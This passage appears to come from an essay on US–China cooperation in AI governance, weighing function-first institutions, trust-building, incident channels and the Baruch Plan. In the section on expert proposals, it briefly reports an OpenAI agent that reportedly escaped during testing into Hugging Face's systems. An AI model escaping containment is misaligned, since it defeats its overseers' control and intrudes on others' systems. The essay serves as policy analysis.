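| Alert channel | +2 | +2 | Yes |
| Exchange of test methods | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Inspected limits on computing power | −6 | −2 | No |
| All three in one treaty | −3 | +1 | No |

A treaty with all three functions fails because the first state would lose 3. Without the limits, each state would gain 3. The second state also prefers this smaller deal, since the full treaty would give it only 1. The bargaining space, meaning the set of agreements that every necessary party prefers to its outside option, therefore contains the alert channel and the exchange of methods but not the full treaty. Because both states gain equally from the smaller deal, concern about relative gains would not block it.

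Sorting can also reveal functions that states should combine:

| Function | First state | Second state | Would both accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adopt the first state's safety standards | +4 | −1 | No |
| The second state gets access to the first's computing power | −1 | +4 | No |
| Both together | +3 | +3 | Yes |

The second state's developers would have to change their systems to meet the standards, and the first state would have to give up scarce computing power. Each function alone would leave one state worse off, and that state would refuse it. Together they leave both states better off, so an analyst who ruled out every function that failed on its own would miss this deal.

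Linkage of this kind gives the first state a new reason to cheat, because once the second state has adopted the standards, the first could withhold the computing power and get 4 instead of 3. By the formula used earlier for training limits, complying is worthwhile if the weight on next year's payoff is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 0), or 0.25. That threshold is low compared with 0.67 for the deep deal on training, but the states now need some way to detect and respond to a breach. Adding the alert channel to this package would also be risky, because a dispute over computing power could then close the channel.

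After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that it should stay narrow. Technical experts would share ways to test for and reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and failures in critical infrastructure. The agenda would exclude export controls, China's policy of releasing its models openly, and Chinese access to American models.

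MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose linkage, and think the United States should not even consider offering China better chips in return for restrictions on Chinese open models. Each side would instead decide for its own reasons how to act on what it learned from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants to exclude export controls from the talks, but he hopes they will lead to modest constraints on AI development in both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander think that is too much to expect.

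MacCarthy and Schonander cite an earlier meeting in Geneva in 2024 as a warning. The United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. They blame the mismatch between the delegations. But China may have sent those officials because it wanted to discuss trade. If so, it may see a purely technical dialogue as a way for the United States to get what it wants without discussing chips.

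### Attempts to sort AI functions by difficulty

In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Klein and Patrick divide AI governance into four functions and examine how rivalry would constrain each. Like Roberts and colleagues, they expect many overlapping institutions instead of one central body.

They put scientific assessment first because it is more technical than political. A panel could avoid some disputes by describing AI without recommending policies, as the IPCC tries to do for climate change. But the IPCC takes six to seven years to complete an assessment, and a report on AI that took that long would be badly out of date.

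Common standards would take longer. Klein and Patrick expect fairly smooth progress on technical details that help products work together, but much less progress on the use of AI for surveillance or censorship, where democracies are unlikely to agree with China and Russia. Groups of like-minded countries might then adopt stricter standards than the United Nations could.

They think sharing the benefits of AI will also be contentious. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that wanted civilian nuclear technology had to accept strict conditions because they had no other supplier. If Western governments attached similar conditions to AI, some countries could turn to China.

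Klein and Patrick consider collective security the hardest of the four functions, partly because AI has produced nothing like the threat of mutual destruction that pushed the United States and the Soviet Union toward arms control. They expect some security measures to be easier, however, such as early warning of AI disasters or voluntary exchanges of information about military systems. This exception is important for the defenders' reply because rivals might accept a hotline but reject an inspectorate, though both are security functions. Ranking broad categories can hide these differences, which are what make sorting by function useful.

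Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use finer categories within a single field. They consider four risks of doing safety research with a rival. The work might advance the most capable AI in general, help the rival's AI in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of research:

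| Area | Advances frontier AI | Helps the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Methods of verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations of AI systems | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
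| Shared infrastructure, such as computing power | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Evaluation methods are riskier for rivals to share than one might expect, because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance in a test can also improve it in use. For instance, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and developers have since built that instruction into some products. Tests for dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking can also reveal what a country's own experts know, while tests for false or biased content usually don't. In the invented exchange of test methods, a gain of 1 for each state might therefore be realistic for tests of bias but quite wrong for tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

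The low ratings for verification are consistent with Coe and Vaynman's finding that inspections expose secrets, because Bucknall and colleagues are rating joint research on verification methods. Two countries can develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used without letting each other into their data centers. The research still carries some risk. Work on verification hardware may require detailed knowledge of a country's chips, and a rival might build in a hidden way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

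One of their historical examples shows that rivals can separate a safe function from a dangerous one even in a very sensitive field. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries benefited from preventing accidents. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets, though a more complicated device might have been impossible to share.

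The ratings are informative about secrecy and power, but not about distributional conflict. Protocols get the lowest rating for every risk, although Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. Two countries could consider a common protocol safe and still spend years arguing over whose to adopt. The study also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so it shows where rivals could work together without much danger, but not whether cooperating would be worthwhile.

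### Accepting different rules for the same purpose

A third attempt looks for agreement in what international bodies have already written. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) draws on a study of 1,041 policy documents from nine bodies, including the United Nations, the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20. Turobov and his co-workers found that these bodies had similar priorities, such as accountability for algorithms, data protection and help for workers, even though their methods differed. Turobov calls this functional equivalence, meaning that different mechanisms can achieve the same outcome. The finding contradicts the prevailing view of AI politics, which suggested that rivalry would be driving these bodies apart.

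Turobov's main example is transparency. APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, relies on policymakers to oversee decisions made with AI. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, wants people to know when AI is involved in a decision about them. The African Union wants AI to fit local cultures, and the G20 relies on shared principles. In his view, all four approaches let people examine, contest and correct AI decisions, so governments could accept one another's approaches without adopting identical rules.

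That could ease the conflict over the two safety tests. If the states keep different tests, each gets 2, because developers have to pass both. If each recognizes the other's test, developers need to pass only one, and the states might get 5 each without either giving way. But developers would choose the easier test. Recognition would therefore replace the dispute over terms with a need for verification, because each state would have to check that the other's test was strict enough.

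The evidence for equivalence is weaker than the number of documents suggests. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analyzed 327 documents from APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. They used a language model for the initial coding, then checked the quotations and developed the themes themselves. They counted a theme as significant for a forum if it came up at least eight times. All four forums shared ten themes, including digital transformation, gender equality and climate policy.

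This is good evidence that governments are concerned with the same subjects. Showing that their rules have the same effects would require comparing results, such as how often people in each region get a mistaken AI decision overturned. Rules on the same subject can differ widely. On data policy, the African Union and ASEAN emphasize local control, while APEC and the G20 emphasize moving data across borders. Turobov and colleagues concede that nobody could merge these approaches into one policy, but call them functionally equivalent because each solves a problem that its members face. Almost any two policies could be equivalent by that standard.

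The bodies may not have reached their priorities independently, either. The G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD, and many states belong to several of the organizations. Convergence that spread through shared members and borrowed texts could still be useful, but it might be less durable than Turobov expects.

Governments that have tried to recognize equivalence have also found it difficult. The European Union allows personal data to flow freely to countries whose protections it judges adequate, and Turobov and colleagues count only 16 such decisions under its current privacy law. They present this as a weakness of the European model, but their own proposal could face the same difficulty because it would require many more such judgments.

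Turobov acknowledges the rivalry between the United States and China but deliberately looks beyond it. His argument is therefore most persuasive for AI products that people in many countries already use, such as systems that score loan applications. It is less useful for limits on frontier AI, where the realist case is strongest.

### What realists can answer

Realists can object that any table of payoffs is a set of guesses, which may go out of date as governments learn what AI can do. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the United States and China. The announcement also made access to American models a more sensitive subject. Anthropic refused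 a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos, and in June the American government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 but kept them on Mythos, the more capable model. Within a few months, the same advance had changed the payoffs by making warnings more valuable and sharing riskier.

Shifting payoffs can make agreement easier as well as harder. In the first invented example, the treaty with all three functions becomes acceptable once the first state's loss from inspected limits falls below 3, which might happen after a serious accident. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when this had happened, since governments have reasons to misstate their payoffs. A state that expects compensation will exaggerate its losses, and the state that has to compensate it will doubt even honest claims.

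Sorting also does not give states an interest in agreeing if they have none. If Leicht is right and every possible arrangement would leave at least one state whose participation is needed worse off, a more detailed list would make the deadlock clearer but would not get the institution built. Defenders can fairly reply that this is still worth knowing, because it would let them stop designing the institution and work on changing what that state wants.

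Separating functions can even prevent a deal that both states would have accepted. Suppose the inspected limits would leave the first state worse off by 2 and the second better off by 5. Combined with the alert channel and the exchange of test methods, they would leave the first state better off by 1 and the second by 8, so both could accept. If the states set up the two easier functions first, they would have to decide on the limits separately, and the first state would refuse them unless the second found another way to compensate it.

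The first state prefers to separate the functions, because it gets 3 that way instead of 1, while the second prefers to combine them and get 8 instead of 3. So they would have to bargain over whether to separate the functions. In this case, an analyst who recommends starting with the easy functions is siding with the first state.

The functions rivals can agree on may also be the ones that matter least. By Ho and colleagues' own account, only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs clearly help to manage geopolitical risk, and these are among the hardest to agree on. Bucknall and colleagues see protocols as safest largely because they put existing knowledge into writing, which may change very little. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In MacCarthy and Schonander's account, neither country's restraint depended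 on the other's, and what the governments negotiated was the timing and setting of the announcement. By Downs and colleagues' measure, that cooperation had almost no depth.

Defenders can answer that an agreement's depth is a poor guide to how much good it does, because a function that requires little change from states may still be valuable. If criminals used AI to attack a country's power grid, a quick message from a rival government over an agreed channel might persuade the country's leaders that the rival was not responsible. The channel would barely change how either state behaves in normal times, yet it could prevent a war.

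Nobody has shown how closely the value of an AI governance function correlates with how much states must sacrifice for it. The realist claim seems most convincing for the race to build more capable systems, since slowing it would require the leading states to give up something they want. It is less convincing for accidents, misunderstandings and crimes that no government wants.

### What a functional typology would have to add

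A typology would be more useful to negotiators if, for each function, it identified the necessary parties, their outside options, the likely losers and the possible enforcers. The table does this for two functions, using rough judgments about the United States and China based on the evidence discussed so far.

| | Alert channel | Inspected limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary parties | The United States and China | The United States, China, and other countries that could host very large training runs |
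| Outside options | Ordinary diplomatic contacts, which may be too slow in a crisis | An open race, which each power may think it can win |
| Likely losers | Few, unless a warning reveals how a government learned of the danger | The leading developers, and any state that expected to win the race |
| Possible enforcers | The recipient, who can ignore a sender that gives false warnings | Mainly the two powers, by resuming their own training or restricting trade |

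The typology would also have to specify what compensation the losers might accept and who would provide it. Lower tariffs, for example, would be worth little if the government offering them could not keep its promise after an election. The typology would also have to specify what the enforcers would gain by acting. The United States might be able to punish a violation of the limits but prefer to use the violation as a reason to resume its own training.

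Each entry would need a date and a note on what could change it. A new way to hide training runs would make the limits harder to enforce, while evidence that neither power could safely win the race would worsen what each could expect without an agreement. Anyone proposing an AI inspectorate would have to explain why the leading state would prefer it to an open race, and revisit that explanation whenever a new model changed the state's chances of winning.

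## The reply that low-cost functions can come before trust

Defenders of function-first design also reply that rivals can start with low-cost functions before they trust each other, and that this makes more demanding agreements possible later. A low-cost function reveals few secrets, imposes few constraints and shifts little power. An alert channel is one example, and it would be much easier to justify to a leading AI state than an inspectorate.

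Low-cost functions could come before trust in three ways. Small steps could show each state that the other means no harm. Joint technical work could create habits of cooperation. And an existing body could have people, contacts and tools ready when politics changes. But any state can easily take a step that requires it to give up almost nothing, so other states may learn very little about it from that step.

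### What a small step reveals

The standard theory comes from Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), which defines trust as one state's estimate of the chance that the other would rather return cooperation than exploit it. States can raise that estimate with costly signals, actions that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd's earlier *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) gives the central condition that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. An untrustworthy state must therefore stand to lose more by sending the signal than it would gain from a false reputation for good faith.

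Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a simple version of Kydd's model. Two states choose whether to cooperate in a first round, see what the other did, and then choose again. In the second round they get:

| Outcome for a state | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
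| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much the early step matters compared with the later one. Let t be each state's trust in the other. When t is below 0.5, these payoffs imply that first-round cooperation reliably identifies a trustworthy state if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If α is below the lower limit, an untrustworthy state will cooperate at first so it can exploit the other state when more is at stake. If α is above the upper limit, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk. When t is 0.2, α must be between 0.4 and about 0.67, so the early step must matter at least 40 percent as much as the later agreement.

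A suitable step exists at any level of trust above zero, so Kydd concludes that states that only want security can always reassure each other. But the range of suitable steps narrows quickly as trust falls. At t = 0.05 it runs only from 0.10 to 0.11, and two very suspicious governments could easily fail to find a step within it.

An alert channel for AI incidents surely has much less than 40 percent of the value of an agreement to limit training. A government that planned to cheat on the limits would still join the channel, so joining is weak evidence of its intentions. Using the channel could be stronger evidence. Admitting that one of its developers had lost control of a model would embarrass a government and give its rival useful information, so a government looking only for advantage would probably keep quiet.

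Kydd's main example of successful reassurance also required major concessions. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of dramatic and often unilateral steps to pull the Soviet Union back from Europe. The steps persuaded even very suspicious Western observers because an expansionist leader would not have taken them.

The experiment by Yoder and Haynes partly supports the theory. They assigned 321 people, almost all undergraduates, to play trustworthy or untrustworthy states for small sums of money. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Trustworthy players were about half of all players, and at the lowest stakes they made less than 60 percent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was only weak evidence of good faith. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85 percent.

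However, when players began with only a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Diplomats may play better than students, but the students knew the exact payoffs and odds, which governments don't know when deciding whether to trust each other over AI.

Low cost also limits what states can learn about each other from the exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, in which neither country's safety measures depend on the other's. Such measures are easy to start and hard for the other side to exploit. But if China tests its models because it fears an accident at home, Washington learns little from the tests about how China would treat the United States. The case for most low-cost functions therefore has to rest mainly on the habits and readiness they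 build.

### Cooperation by habit

In *A Working Peace System* (1943), the political theorist David Mitrany argued against trying to build peace through a world federation, because states would not surrender their sovereignty all at once. He proposed a separate international agency for each practical task, such as shipping or aviation, with whatever members and powers the task required. He expected national borders to matter less to people as they came to depend on these agencies. Function-first design uses much the same method, but Mitrany also expected the agencies' work to change politics gradually.

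Some realists took this reply seriously. Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century realist, argued in his introduction to a 1966 collection of Mitrany's work that the future of civilization depended on the functional approach overcoming nationalism.

For the United States and China, the argument is that officials should get used to talking before an emergency requires it, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology say in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Suppose Beijing warns Washington that a developer has "lost control" of a model. This could mean that the model ignored an instruction, or that it copied itself onto computers in another country. Officials who had spent two years comparing test reports would probably know which was meant, or whom to call to find out.

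Such habits require repeated meetings between the same people and some protection from disputes over other subjects. AI talks have had little of either. Washington and Beijing held an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American administration changed. China's commerce ministry said the two governments held their next one in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The trade consultations give the AI talks regular meetings and senior attention, but a breakdown over tariffs could interrupt them.

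Mitrany's tasks were also easier to separate from military rivalry. Airlines need common rules for landing, and sharing those rules hardly helps anyone win a war. But a method for testing whether a model can break into a power company's network helps both the network's defenders and its attackers. Cooperation on AI could become a habit, but officials on each side would have to keep asking what the other was learning from it.

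### When it pays to be ready

The argument from readiness requires only that the early body be useful if something else, such as a serious accident or a new government, changes intentions. Similarly, scientists had studied how to detect nuclear explosions before the superpowers agreed to ban most tests in 1963.

Let c be the cost of building the body now, p the chance of a political opening while it lasts, and v the extra value of having it ready at that point instead of improvising. Building early pays if

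c < p × v

Suppose the body costs 1, the chance of an opening is 0.1, and being ready for one would be worth 30. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the body is worth building even though the opening will probably never come. The cost would exceed the expected benefit only if the chance fell below about 3 percent.

The body could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. For example, a government might cut its own monitoring because it expected a warning through the channel that never arrived. If such false assurance has a 0.2 chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 15, it adds an expected loss of 3. The total expected loss is then 4, against a benefit of 3, so the body is worth building only if the chance of an opening is above about 13 percent.

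These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But they show why "it costs almost nothing" is not a sufficient argument. A hotline's running costs may be trivial compared with the harm from relying on it wrongly.

### A draft in the drawer or a working body

Leicht, who thinks meaningful governance before a crisis is "nearly impossible", agrees with preparing early but would mostly prepare drafts. Leicht wants researchers to imagine many different events that could lead to a treaty, and to write narrow measures for each that leaders could adopt at short notice.

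Such drafts should use the language of the officials who would handle the crisis, so a proposal prompted by job losses should read like labor policy and one prompted by a cyberattack like security policy. Leaders should be able to adopt one part of a draft without the rest, and it should still work if fewer countries join or enforcement is weaker than planned. Leicht admits this is less satisfying than designing a complete institution, and that critics will complain that each draft misses the case they fear most.

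Defenders of early institutions would keep the drafts but also set up some of the bodies now. The choice between the two depends on how much more useful a working body would be than a good document. Suppose a draft costs 0.1 and would be worth 11 in an opening, compared with 30 for the body:

| Preparation | Cost | Expected benefit | Expected loss from false assurance | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
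| Draft only | 0.1 | 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Body, with no risk of false assurance | 1 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0 | +2.0 |
| Body, with a 0.2 risk | 1 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | −1.0 |

With these figures, the body is better than the draft only if the chance of false assurance is below about 7 percent. A higher chance of a political opening would favor the body, which would be worth more than the draft if an opening came.

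The case for founding an institution now is strongest for functions that depend on people and practice, such as incident response. Drafting a plan in advance does not train evaluators or build the kind of relationship in which an official in Beijing answers a call because she knows the caller. The case is weakest for functions that depend on wording, since the text of an agreement, the technical definitions and a list of steps can all be drafted in advance.

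Some of those people can be trained without any international body. Since April 2024, the national laboratories and the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment and helped the company develop filters for dangerous requests. This experience would be valuable in any later talks, and the United States did not need China's agreement to gain it. Leicht also wants governments beyond the two AI powers, including likely mediators such as Switzerland and Qatar, to learn more before a crisis, since uninformed governments would be unpredictable negotiators.

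### What experts proposed for Washington and Beijing

Leicht wrote before the United States and China revived their dialogue. Since then, experts in both countries have suggested specific functions for it, most of which would require little from either country.

The Asia Society analysis *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts a process lasting at least one or two years that would produce several loosely connected channels. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University would begin with emergency contact points between government agencies. Both proposals overlap considerably with MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal at Brookings.

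| Proposal | Main functions | What it excludes or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular exchange of methods for testing and controlling models; contact between meetings when something urgent happens | Treaties, shared norms, export controls |
| Asia Society | Links between technical evaluators, with political oversight; joint measures against cyberattacks and biological misuse | A single arms-control treaty |
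| Xiao | Emergency contacts; incident reporting; a regular technical working group; voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities | Any attempt to settle all of AI governance at once |

Xiao cites a recent incident as evidence that such links are needed. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain it. The case shows that foreign technology can help in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for an official channel, because anyone can download an open model without contacting the Chinese government.

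The proposals differ on what is holding cooperation back. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political, and recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. This would make a supposedly low-cost function more costly for Washington. If Washington had to delay an export rule before every round of talks, c would include whatever China gained from the delay.

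Asia Society does not deny the mistrust, but thinks the bureaucracies may be the more immediate constraint. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the people who understand frontier models well enough to make decisions about them lack the authority to do so. Xiao describes a similar gap.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models. It has no power to regulate, and its agreements with developers are voluntary. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new director after four days. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury leads the dialogue because the talks grew out of trade negotiations, but it has a small staff and little history in AI.

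China has a similar problem. Its closest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes rather than an agency. Several of its members test models, but the network itself does not. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international talks but cannot give orders to the security services, the armed forces or the economic planners. An American evaluator who wanted to compare results with a Chinese one would first have to find out who was allowed to share them.

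Analysts draw different lessons from the failure of the 2024 dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander blame mismatched delegations and regard the American team as technical experts. Asia Society blames mainly the dialogue's reliance on generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council. Both are describing a delegation led by the same two officials, so they disagree about what counts as technical expertise. In either case, sending better-qualified people would not be enough if a new administration could dismiss them.

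This gives some support to the argument from readiness. If leaders suddenly wanted a serious agreement, neither government would have a settled team to carry it out. A modest dialogue might force each to decide who was responsible. Asia Society hopes for this effect, but the Geneva talks did not produce such a team in either country.

### The ways a cheap body can backfire

Governments that must agree on a text often settle for what the most reluctant of them will sign. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thinks AI is not ready for arms control and suggests standards, principles and guidelines instead, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These may be realistic, but such documents easily become vague. A weak text could make a stronger one harder to reach if later negotiators treat it as their starting point.

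MacCarthy and Schonander avoid this problem by ruling out even shared norms. American and Chinese scientists can compare ways of stopping a model from escaping a test environment without agreeing on any text. But neither government has promised anything, so either can stop as soon as the exchange becomes inconvenient.

Early institutions also take up the time of people who could be doing other work. Leicht complains that many policy institutes spend much of their effort proposing institutions in advance of a crisis, while few people work on bringing states' interests closer together. Officials face the same choice. If CAISI's evaluators spend a month preparing for talks, they aren't testing models that month. In the readiness calculation, c was 1. If the evaluators' other work would have been worth 2.5, c should be 3.5, which is more than the expected benefit of 3.

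This objection is stronger against a new organization with its own building than against a contact point. It is also weaker against work that a government needs anyway. For example, an evaluator who writes a clear description of a test for Chinese counterparts can also give it to an American laboratory.

Intelligence gathering is a more serious concern. Chinese researchers have argued that they need access to a model to assess its safety properly, but Asia Society notes that officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology. Beijing also has reason to be suspicious, because American laboratories work closely with US security agencies. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about AI and cyberattacks, but its main job is spying, so it is an awkward participant in an exchange meant to build confidence. The United States has also decided to classify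 the benchmark it uses to identify models with dangerous cyber abilities, since publishing the threshold could reveal what its own hackers can do.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests "selective sharing", in which the two governments start by exchanging limited information about incidents, including by discussing what is already public. This greatly reduces the risk, but it also reduces the benefit. Officials can read public reports without a secure channel, though discussing them might show how the other side interprets them. The exchange becomes more valuable only as the governments add facts they would rather keep secret, and then it is no longer a low-cost function.

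Finally, a government can use a weak body as an excuse for doing nothing more. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). They also plan to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) calls the channel thinner than its name suggests. By several accounts, it began as just an open line between the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

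Yang also thinks a hotline is the wrong model for much of AI risk. A few states hold nuclear weapons in known places, whereas AI models spread through companies and developers worldwide. On OpenRouter, a service that developers use to reach many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A hotline between two officials would help little if neither knew that someone in a third country had modified one of these models for an attack.

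The harm the excuse does depends on what the governments would have done without it. If Washington and Beijing would otherwise have created a technical body, the channel may have prevented a better institution. If they would otherwise have done nothing, it has done very little harm, and criticizing it for being small is misplaced. Yang's criticism assumes that something better was available in September, which is hard to establish from outside the negotiations.

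The danger of relying on a channel that does not work is easier to reduce. The two governments could send test messages at irregular times, record how long a technically competent reply took, and let the arrangement lapse if replies stopped. Suppose these drills cost another 0.2 and cut the chance of false assurance from 20 percent to 2 percent. The body's net value would rise from −1 to 3 − 1.2 − 0.3 = 1.5, which is higher than the draft's. A government that refused to take part would also reveal something about how it intended to use the channel.

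## Whether modest functions have grown into binding ones

A hotline that works in every drill might still be only a hotline in fifty years, or it might grow into a body that limits what its members do. AI institutions are too young to show which is more likely, but governments have been trying to control dangerous military technologies for more than a century, and that record offers some evidence. If realists are right, binding rules should appear when the strongest states come to want them, whether or not a suitable body already exists, while advocates of early institutions would expect an existing body to bring those rules sooner or make them more demanding.

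### A plan that began with physics

In January 1946, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American government asked five consultants for a proposal to take to the commission: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan. It is usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.

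The consultants' proposal is a very pure case of function-first design. They first considered an inspectorate, because most people who had thought about the problem wanted one. But the steps that produce fuel for a power station are largely the same as those that produce material for a bomb. If governments kept their own plants and promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to catch any that broke the promise. The consultants estimated that one plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Inspectors could not look for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of, and few talented people would want the job. The consultants unanimously rejected inspection as the main safeguard.

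The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving safer work to governments and companies. This would make inspection much simpler, because any government that ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would do its own research, so its staff would know as much as anyone trying to evade them. It would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could respond with the plants on theirs.

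The consultants took power into account in judging inspection, which they thought would fail mainly because of national rivalry. But they set aside the transition, in which the United States would give up its bombs, plants and secrets in stages. They wrote that the order and timing of these stages "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked, and they left the schedule to negotiators. They also assured American readers that if the plan broke down midway, the existing plants would still be on American soil. For the Soviet Union, those plants meant placing its uranium under foreign control while its rival stayed ahead.

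Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the commission that June, kept the Authority and added penalties. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and wanted no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. In its history of the episode, Los Alamos National Laboratory contrasts Baruch's plan with the consultants' approach, which relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

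Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported to Washington that Gromyko wanted a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, the Soviet plan provided for sanctions, but through the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

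Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to move first, and Gromyko's required the United States to. Some invented numbers show why the order mattered so much. Suppose each side gains 10 if control succeeds, and a side that gives something up loses 40 if its partner then stops halfway. The side that moves first should accept only if it puts the chance of betrayal at 20 percent or less, because at 20 percent the expected gain (0.8 × 10) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 40). Dividing a transfer into small steps usually reduces the risk of each one, but this works poorly for atomic weapons because a few hidden bombs may be worth nearly as much as a large stock, and nobody can take back technical knowledge after sharing it. Acheson's committee thought that even the first disclosures might save a capable rival a year of a five-year program.

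The two sides also differed over how long the American lead would last. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected it to last three or four years at most, which was a reason to trade it away while it still had value. President Truman, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, but they tested one in 1949.

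The commission approved the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none. The New York Herald Tribune report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* says that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and that Gromyko again objected to losing the veto. He could still block the plan in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, considers the plan dead by early 1947. It says American forces were demobilizing while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so Washington would not give up its bombs without adequate controls.

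Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway draws on cables from Stalin's files. In August 1945, Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb. In October 1946, a Soviet scientist warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether, and the following month Stalin agreed to propose inspection bodies. Holloway thinks this attention to detail does not show that Stalin wanted an agreement, because a coherent Soviet alternative also helped deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

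This is strong evidence for the realists. The consultants understood the technical problem better than almost anyone else, but it made little difference because neither power would take the risk that control required. However, they were proposing one of the most demanding international bodies ever designed, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a modest one could grow.

### An agency that waited for its main job

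President Eisenhower's proposal for an atomic energy agency, in December 1953, was far less ambitious. The resulting body, the IAEA, opened in 1957, mainly to promote civilian uses. Roehrlich, in *Inspectors for Peace*, calls its founding an act of unprecedented cooperation between the Cold War superpowers. Yet it began with almost nothing to do. David Fischer, who worked there from 1957 to 1981, recalled its early years in a 1987 article. Of the four tasks that Fischer, in *Looking back*, attributes to Eisenhower, none was in early prospect when the agency opened:

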